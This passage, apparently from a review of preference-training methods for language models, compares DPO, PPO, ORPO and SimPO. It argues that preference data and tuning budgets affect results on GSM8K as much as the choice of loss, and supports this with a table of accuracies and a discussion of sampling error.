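A better test of robustness would give each method the same small number of random trials, with settings drawn from the range recommended in its paper, and repeat the search many times. The average best score after one, two, four and eight trials would show what a user who can run only a few trials can expect.

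### The data can matter more than the loss

Ivison and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, improved performance by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks.

Dokmeci and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by combining three preference methods with four ways of generating pairs. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write five solutions per problem by plain sampling, chain-of-thought prompting, tree search, or listing five different approaches and then following each one. Each dataset had 1,097 to 1,586 pairs. The table shows the best accuracy on GSM8K, where the model scored 76.1% before preference training.

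| Source of pairs | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 77.6% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| Chain of thought | 77.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Tree search | 79.0% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Five approaches | 77.2% | 81.2% | 83.2% |

On average, the best and worst datasets for a given method differed by 3.7 points, and the best and worst methods for a given dataset differed by 2.6. The choice of dataset therefore mattered somewhat more, although comparing four datasets tends to produce a wider range than comparing three methods. Each score is also the best of five epochs, and sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 problems is about 1 point.

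The averages obscure how strongly the differences between methods depended on the preference pairs. With chain-of-thought pairs, the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other, but with pairs from five approaches, SimPO beat ORPO by 6.0 points. Unequal tuning may have contributed to that gap. The team tried eight settings for DPO, six for SimPO and only three for ORPO, and they ran ORPO without the β that had improved it in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments.
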